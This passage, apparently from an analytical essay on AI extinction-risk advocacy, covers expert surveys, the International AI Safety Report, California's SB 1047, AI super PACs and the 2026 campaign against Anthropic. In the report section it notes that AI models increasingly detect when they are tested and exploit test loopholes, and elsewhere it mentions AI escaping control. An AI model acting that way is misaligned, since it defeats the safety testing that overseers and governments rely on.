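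The exact percentages are not very reliable. Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by almost a factor of a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

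The 15% response rate also leaves a lot of room for error. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Among all the researchers surveyed, the true share could be as low as about 6% if every nonrespondent would have given a chance below 10%, or over 90% if they would all have given at least 10%. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires assumptions about the researchers who didn't respond.

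Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of invited researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried researchers within each group could still have been more likely to answer.

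The survey also had ties to the funders. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records a grant of $345,000 from Open Philanthropy to AI Impacts, which led the survey. The grant followed earlier support in June 2022, and the funder updated the amount in March 2024, so it probably paid for the 2023 survey. About $139,000 of it could have gone to rewards for 2,778 participants. Grace and colleagues thank Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Dan Hendrycks for their help, and Hendrycks and Bengio were among the respondents who agreed to be named. Two people cannot shift a median of 1,321 answers, but supporters of the cause could have influenced the choice of questions, which Dietterich objected to.

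### Newer surveys

No later survey has fully replaced this one. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers to represent researchers' opinion. The paper also reports how 241 language models answered the same question, but their answers add little independent support because the models learned from text that people wrote, including text about this debate.

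Researchers seem to have become more willing to slow down. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys' questions differ too much to measure the shift since 2023. But the 2023 survey found slightly more support for going faster than for going slower, so a majority for slowing or stopping is a notable change. AI advanced greatly in the more than three years between the pause letter and the newest survey.

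Experts who agree about the pace of AI development still disagree about its dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030, from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power and by disinformation. Extinction might have ranked differently without the five-year limit, but these experts did not share one greatest worry that a single letter could have expressed.

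### Why experts disagree

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to behave like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself that nobody had designed.

Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

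That inference is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that funded Field's study, and they would naturally know the terms and share the concern.

Field's more useful result is how much ordinary experts' views overlap. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A signature list would have counted these people as supporters or left them out, depending on which statement the organizer sent them.

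Field also tried to change the experts' minds. Each read one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of the danger by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but no passage changed opinions significantly. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per passage, so it could have missed a modest effect.

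This comes closest to testing whether the source of a warning matters, but it cannot settle the question because the author and the text both changed. A proper test would give everyone the same warning and vary only its source, such as a professor, a company head or a nonprofit. No known experiment has done this with the 2023 statements, so the common assumption that Hinton's name persuaded people, or that Altman's put them off, is still a guess.

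### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, and more than 100 experts contributed in total. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

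Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then senior advisers, companies, civil society organizations and the panel commented on a full draft. The writers decided which feedback to accept. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the people named in it do not necessarily agree with all of it.

The organizers of an open letter settle the text, invite people to endorse it and leave out anyone who refuses, so the result does not include critics. The report, by contrast, had critics working on it. Sayash Kapoor, who had said the pause letter spread sci-fi fears, was one of the writers. His co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Hinton, Russell and Dietterich, who had turned down the 2023 survey. Their participation makes a one-sided account harder to publish, but it does not show that they accept the warning about extinction.

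The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a possible malfunction of AI, in about eight pages that follow a section on ordinary reliability problems. This is much more restrained than the one-sentence 2023 statement that placed AI extinction risk alongside nuclear war. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks already causing documented harm from those that are uncertain but could be severe. They also report that AI models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Safety testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability, and governments rely on such tests for early warning of loss of control.

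Bengio and colleagues narrowed the International AI Safety Report in 2026 to risks from the most advanced systems. The previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which they now leave largely to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Critics who feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms can reasonably cite this change as evidence, though the new edition still covers fraud, sexual imagery made without consent, and effects on jobs.

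The report also does not declare a scientific consensus. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls the first edition the best available synthesis of the evidence but argues that AI has no established process for forming a consensus. He contrasts this with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly to reach agreement, use standard terms tied to numerical probabilities where they remain uncertain, and record dissent. Bommasani helped write both editions, so his praise is weaker evidence than his criticism. Politicians can cite the report as evidence that scientists take loss of control seriously, but not as a finding that most scientists expect it.

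### Where science and advocacy overlap

Many of the scientists involved also have ties to advocates or their funders. Russell has advised the Future of Life Institute, and Krueger received a large grant from Open Philanthropy. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit to develop safer AI, and the Financial Times reported that its first donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. By then he had signed both 2023 statements and was already chairing the international report, so these donations cannot explain his change of view, though they do give him a reason to stay on good terms with the donors.

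The Future of Life Institute supported and helped to run a survey of 111 national security experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents the survey as showing "urgent concerns" about catastrophic risks. The partnership is public, but because the Future of Life Institute has a position on the subject, the result is weaker evidence of independent opinion than a similar finding from a neutral sponsor would be.

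The ties are closest among full-time safety researchers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many of the researchers and funders live in the same few cities, and some are friends, housemates or couples. Paul Christiano, for example, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer warns that people in such a small circle may mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so it funds some criticism of the field it built.

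These connections matter less for the survey than for warnings that several prominent people issue together, when readers count each person as an independent source. Most of the survey's respondents were ordinary AI researchers who had published at a major conference. Despite the survey's faults, their answers are the best evidence that concern extended well beyond the advocates' circle.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that others soon backed him, including Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's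 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Coxon denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt" and said executives toned it down for the press. Hendrycks had said much the same about industry leaders in 2023, while promoting his own statement. Coxon is a better witness on this point because he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and was giving up his job, though he too was reporting what others had said in private.

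## Legislation, counter-campaigns and the break with AI companies, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, OpenAI and Google were opposing a California bill that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had helped draft. Leaders of both companies had signed the extinction statement fifteen months earlier, as had Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In November 2026, the center led a campaign declaring that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

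### The center's part in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, announced plans in mid-2023 to write an AI safety bill, and asked the center for help. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so the center created the separate Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Friedman's *California’s Controversial AI Bill* quotes Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, as saying on a podcast that "we were getting lots of inquiries from policymakers". The extinction statement had probably made the center easier to find, although Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, traces Wiener's interest to conversations and discussion evenings in San Francisco.

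The fund co-sponsored the bill, SB 1047, with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers of the most powerful models would have had to assess the risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to a later summary by the California State Assembly.

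Friedman wrote that the fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin said the fund gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff "made the final call". The legislature's analysis named the fund, so its involvement was public.

### The complaint against Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, played "a big role in drafting" the bill, according to Fortune (2024). He testified for it on 2 July 2024. Two weeks later, Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded to sell AI security tools, announced its public launch. Friedman pointed out that he could profit from a law that made developers prove their models were safe and that his company's tests might become the standard for everyone else.

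Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits resembled an accountant's, checking whether a company had done what it said it would, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. This was only a partial answer because, as Friedman noted, an auditor needs test results to check, and Gray Swan could have sold the tools that produced them.

On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on the bill. Astral Codex Ten values the stake at about $20 million.

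The complaint was fair when critics made it, because Gray Swan had been operating in secret when Hendrycks testified and the public could not easily have known about his stake. But he gave up the stake within about ten days of the launch and kept supporting the bill, which is hard to explain if he was supporting it for the money.

### Who opposed the bill

Whether a company's head had signed the extinction statement was a poor predictor of the company's position on SB 1047. The positions in this table come mainly from Astral Codex Ten.

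| Company | Did its head sign in 2023? | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed |
| Google | The head of Google DeepMind did | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Yes | Hesitant at first, then cautiously favorable |
| Meta | No | Opposed |
| xAI | No | Supported |

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it supported the aim of developing the most advanced models safely but wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". It warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California, and listed federal bills and voluntary commitments it had backed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, but was still worried about overly broad enforcement. Lovely (2024) argued in The Nation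 that industry leaders say they want regulation but oppose attempts to regulate them.

Other opponents attacked the bill's backers. When Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, saw a list of supporting organizations with ties to effective altruism, he wrote "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). A campaigner at From the New World said the bill served "only AI Doom's billionaire donors". The campaigner also accused the center of advertising the removal of a proposed state regulator when legislators had only renamed it. This accusation seems right, because the Assembly's summary still describes a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models.

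Other critics called the bill a scheme by the largest AI companies to keep out competitors. Astral Codex Ten argues that the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta proved these critics "exactly wrong". Their opposition is strong evidence that those three companies were not behind this bill. But a company can oppose one law while hoping for a weaker one that suits it, and OpenAI's request for federal rules is consistent with that.

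As with the pause letter, some supporters did not share the organizers' main fear. Encode Justice recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the policy writer Dean Ball complained that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Ball worried that the safety movement would ally with anyone hostile to AI. Some socialist writers had become more sympathetic to the movement because it was now fighting large companies.

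The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". In securitization terms, the center had persuaded the legislature to accept both the threat and a binding measure against it, but the governor alone could still block it.

Newsom then set up a working group on the subject, and in September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53. It requires developers of advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A California State Senate press release presented it as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field". SB 53 burdens the companies less than SB 1047 would have, because they had already promised to do much of what it requires.

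### OpenAI's subpoenas

By then Calvin had moved to Encode (formerly Encode Justice), a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy brought him a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications about the bill, according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). The company also subpoenaed Encode. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas.

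OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who was challenging the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the brief and Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. The group handed over no documents.

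Kwon's suspicion that nonprofits were secretly helping OpenAI's rival resembled an earlier charge of concealment, made by critics in 2023 who suspected them of helping OpenAI itself. It is reasonable to ask who funds an advocacy group, but OpenAI asked for far more. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, wrote that he would have said Musk did not fund him if OpenAI had simply asked. Instead, he said, the company in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about its restructuring.

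Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine in litigation and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. In one comment, OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Calvin thought this might have exempted OpenAI from important parts of the law. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

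### The accusation from the White House

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Critics had made this argument since 2023, but now a senior official was using it against state laws his administration disliked.

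Anthropic's Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". He also stressed how much the company agreed with Vice President JD Vance.

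Anthropic favored some regulation, but Sacks exaggerated its role. Wiener and the nonprofits had started the most contested state bill, and Anthropic had hesitated before giving it qualified support. Sacks credited a company with work that nonprofits had done, as Kayser-Bril later did in describing the extinction statement.

### A call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it.

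Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed again. The other signatories included Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

The institute's new statement was nearly as short as the Center for AI Safety's, which left signatories less to disagree with, but it made a demand, as the pause letter had. The demand was stronger than the letter's because a prohibition with conditions might never end. It no longer depended on the vague phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", but someone would still have to decide when scientists agreed, and a company could insist that its next model was not superintelligent. Hinton, who had rejected a general halt to AI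 research in 2023, now endorsed halting work on superintelligence.

The new signatories also served a different purpose. Bannon's signature shows Republican politicians that they can support a ban without losing their voters, though it is not evidence of whether engineers can control advanced AI. Since public support was one of the two conditions, people without technical knowledge had a clearer reason to sign than in 2023.

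### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. Public First, a rival network that favored stronger safeguards, followed months later.

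| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money reported | About $100 million at launch | More than $80 million raised by 30 June 2026 |
| Known large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

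The figures come mostly from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Public First's total comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

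Despite that headline, Anthropic (2026) says its two gifts of $20 million were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". A restricted gift can still support election spending indirectly if it covers costs that would otherwise come from unrestricted money. Anthropic gave the second $20 million in July, after Public First had announced its $80 million. The two gifts together would make up about two-fifths of the money announced by then.

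Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First spent nearly twice as much on that race as Leading the Future did, so the side asking for regulation was not always outspent. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. The $21.3 million is slightly less than the total from Stan's figures.

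AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole cycle. Leading the Future backed mostly safe candidates in the general election, but its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which also counted cryptocurrency committees, similarly concluded that most of the money in competitive races had backed losers. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

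Public First's budget is better evidence that an AI company has paid for safety advocacy than anything critics found in 2023. But Public First is separate from the two nonprofits behind the 2023 statements and did not exist when they published them.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, a record. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety and its allies released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. They say the company has used "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

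The center added in its announcement that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and in February had dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development, according to the summary in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

The signatories disagree about much else. They include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger, the founders of PauseAI and its American branch, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Other signatories include Thomas Wolf of the open-source company Hugging Face, Émile P. Torres, a prominent critic of the philosophy behind much of the safety movement, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, two Nobel laureates and three winners of the Fields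 Medal in mathematics. The roughly 90 names displayed do not include Hinton, Bengio or Russell. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The wording helps to explain the range of signatories. An accelerationist can take "self-serving regulation" to mean rules that burden Anthropic's competitors, which was Sacks's complaint, while a safety campaigner can take it to mean rules too weak to restrain Anthropic. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic had leaked the previous month. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to it from the safety side in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see passed. The signatures therefore show that people with very different views distrust Anthropic, but they don't show that these people distrust it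 for the same reason.

The Center for AI Safety at first understated its role in the statement. The statement's website names no organizer, though its contact addresses belong to the center. On launch day, the center wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the statement. Constantin had identified it as the organizer within a day of the launch, so the center did not conceal much. But critics had accused it of hidden coordination, and it would have done better to disclose its role at once. Hendrycks had also become an adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, in 2023, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed the statement.

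Anthropic had answered the general accusation two months earlier, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its scaling policy, which the center says Anthropic had weakened. This defense of how carefully it builds its models does not answer the many signatories who object to its building them at all.

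In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under the name So8res, Soares responded to AI executives' claim that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He was unsure whether that could ever justify building superintelligence, but argued that anyone who believes it has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that force the choice.

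### Did the companies gain from the 2023 warning?

The Center for AI Safety's work on SB 1047 is the best evidence against the idea that it served the AI companies. The center began that work within about a year of the extinction statement, and the bill would have put legal duties on firms whose leaders had signed the statement. The 2026 campaign against Anthropic is weaker evidence about 2023, because an organization can change a lot in three years. The Future of Life Institute's independence from the companies was less in doubt, because it had already called on them to pause in its open letter.

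This evidence doesn't settle whether the companies benefited, because a nonprofit can help a company without meaning to. The center's press release listed Amodei prominently among the extinction statement's signatories, and the center now says that Anthropic has used a reputation for safety to gain a commercial advantage. If that is right, the 2023 statement may have contributed to the reputation. But Anthropic also sold some of the world's best AI models, and nobody has shown how much of its value came from seeming safe or from Amodei's signature.

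El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues more broadly that talk of extinction lets dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety and gain "immunity from antitrust and privacy regulation", but identifies no company that gained such immunity this way. The argument also assumes that AI systems show no sign of the abilities safety researchers fear, an assumption that was already doubtful in 2025 and is much harder to defend now.

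By 2026 the fear was also hurting the companies. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that they had underestimated public anger at data centers and at AI systems that, by their makers' own account, would automate jobs and "maybe kill us all". OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign against the kind of regulation the warning had encouraged. Executives who had signed for the publicity in 2023 could have benefited that year and still regretted signing by 2026.

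## Three models of what these organizations were

Since 2023, critics have accused AI safety nonprofits of serving the AI companies and, later, of secretly helping one of OpenAI's rivals. Political scientists have less hostile terms for groups that try to change policy without holding office. They might describe the organizations behind the 2023 statements as members of a community of experts or an advocacy network, or as functional actors in a process of securitization. Each description implies different expectations about the organizations' behavior, which can be checked against the events of 2023.

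### Epistemic communities

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a group of recognized experts who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging claims, and a policy project.

These criteria exclude several similar-looking groups. Economists as a whole share a body of knowledge but no political aim, so Haas counts them as a profession. A subgroup such as the Keynesians, however, can be an epistemic community. Interest groups and social movements share an aim but have no agreed account of causes. In a study of whaling from the same journal issue, the scientists who studied whales were the epistemic community, the industry's managers were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

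Haas expected officials to consult such experts when they were uncertain, especially after a shock. The experts would then influence how officials understood the problem, and that influence would last longer if they gained a foothold in government departments. Britain in 2023 fits this well. After the shock of ChatGPT and GPT-4, its science department was short of expertise and turned to safety researchers. Haas would expect any successful epistemic community to enter government this way, whoever paid for its research, though critics saw the safety researchers' arrival as a sign of capture.

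Haas also allowed that leaders sometimes ask experts for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can blame the experts if it fails. Sunak was talking about British leadership on AI before the taskforce named its advisers, so their recruitment does not show that they changed his mind.

In 2020 Belfield used five conditions from Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) to assess how persuasive the AI community was likely to be. The same conditions give a mixed result for 2023.

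| Condition for influence | Situation in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| The experts can reach decision-makers | Met in Britain, and partly in Washington and Brussels |
| Respected figures exist, and the experts' aims suit existing institutions | Partly met: governments accepted safety testing but not a pause, and estimates of extinction risk varied with the wording of the question |
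| The experts act early or in a technical phase | Met in Britain, but the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021 |
| The experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Credible, but divided |

Belfield predicted that the chance to influence policy would shrink as the subject became less new and more political, but thought sudden advances, such as in language models, might keep posing new problems. ChatGPT was one such advance. Belfield was less sure that the community would stay united.

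The quarrel over the pause letter set researchers who feared losing control of AI against others who worried about discrimination and exploited workers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller measured this division between safety and ethics research in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

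Co-authorship doesn't show what people believe, and about half of these authors had published work with keywords from both fields. Still, the result suggests that what Belfield called "the AI community" was at least two communities by 2023, only one of which was warning of extinction. Belfield also counted campaigners and nonprofit staff as members, which makes the group much broader than Haas's professionals. Belfield described the Future of Life Institute's role in this community as coordinating open letters, a more modest role than being an expert body.

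Neither group of signatories was an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because its members shared a concern but not an account of causes or a policy project. Moshe Vardi signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line. Yudkowsky and Altman both signed the extinction statement, though Yudkowsky wanted to shut down the work Altman was leading. The signatories were closer to a social movement. The safety researchers who expected advanced AI to pursue goals of its own fit Haas's definition much better.

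### Whose standards of evidence?

Before 2023, people worried about AI risk had developed many of their ideas among themselves. They argued on web forums, advised each other on careers, made forecasts, wrote safety papers and competed for prizes. Through these activities, people who later worked in companies, universities and policy organizations acquired similar values and ways of judging claims. Transformer suggests that by building their own intellectual world, they escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

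Such a world can meet Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community, which requires only that members agree among themselves on how to test a claim. Another political scientist, Ernst Haas, wanted members to accept tests from outside as well. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. This was a small pilot sample that Navaie coded alone, and the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28% within the margin of error. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, so the researchers were candid about uncertainty even though outsiders had rarely checked their work.

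Part of the difficulty is that nobody can safely let a superhuman AI try to escape control to see whether it would succeed, whereas an engineer can load a test bridge until it collapses.

Hinton and Bengio had earned their reputations in mainstream AI research, where public benchmarks let researchers compare results. That gave them a stronger claim to public attention than most safety specialists had. Their proven expertise in building neural networks also made them good judges of how fast AI was advancing. But forecasting whether a future system will escape control is a different skill, in which nobody had a track record, so their views on where AI would lead were less reliable.

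Haas proposed a test for telling experts from lobbyists. If evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. Hinton and Bengio passed the test in reverse by joining the debate when new AI systems changed their beliefs. The two nonprofits have not yet faced the original test, because AI's continued advance has given them little reason to withdraw. Haas also observed that ties within a community discourage its members from recanting, so even sincere experts might fail the test.

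### Advocacy networks

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) describes networks of campaigners who share values, such as a commitment to human rights, but need not agree on the science of a problem. These networks can include foundations, journalists and sympathetic officials as well as campaign groups. Grants, friendly legislators and organizations that promote one another's work are therefore normal in such a network, whether or not its members have a common plan.

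Keck and Sikkink sorted the methods of these networks into four kinds of politics, and advocates used all four in 2023.

**Information politics** means getting useful facts quickly to people who can act on them. The AI Policy Institute did this by taking its polls to lawmakers. Most of a network's power comes from its reputation for accuracy, so mistakes like the one in the institute's best-known finding are damaging.

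**Symbolic politics** means using a familiar image or event to explain an unfamiliar problem. The center's 22-word statement grouped AI with nuclear war and pandemics when Covid-19 was still a fresh memory.

**Leverage politics** means persuading someone more powerful to apply pressure. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked governments for a moratorium that it could not impose itself, and PauseAI tried to pressure OpenAI through its investor Microsoft.

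**Accountability politics** means holding powerful people to their own words. The pause letter quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review might "at some point" be important before training future systems, and said that point had come. The extinction statement was later useful in a similar way, because anyone could compare what the company heads had signed with how their companies lobbied. An organization that wanted to hold the companies to account would have sought the same signatures that critics have treated as a sign that the center was helping the companies. However, no evidence shows that the center was thinking that far ahead.

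Keck and Sikkink also found that campaigns do best when identifiable people suffer bodily harm and a short causal chain links that harm to whoever is responsible. Extinction from AI has no victims yet, and experts dispute every link in the chain. This helps explain why Americans agreed with the extinction statement but ranked AI low among their concerns. It also fits the later rise in searches for "AI regulation", which came only after the chatbot suicides gave the problem identifiable victims.

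A less admiring view of advocacy groups is also common. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) note that scholars describe them as "savvy interest groups" that make the most of opportunities and scarce resources. Keck and Sikkink had also written that activists seek resources and conduct public relations, but they saw this positively. The pause letter's release two weeks after GPT-4 fits the description of a group that uses opportunities well.

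If the search for resources had also determined the organizations' positions, they would likely have avoided offending people who could help them. The pause letter and the center's work on SB 1047 offended such people. Both campaigns brought publicity, which is also a resource, but the organizations could have gotten it in safer ways.

### Functional actors

Three securitization theorists introduced functional actors in a 1998 book and then did little more with the idea. One of them, Barry Buzan, told Rita Floyd that they had plucked the term "out of the air" while writing the book. In *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, Floyd found that most of the book's examples already had another role. Arms manufacturers and environmental groups ask governments to act, which makes them requesters. Armies carry out exceptional measures, and polluting companies cause the threat.

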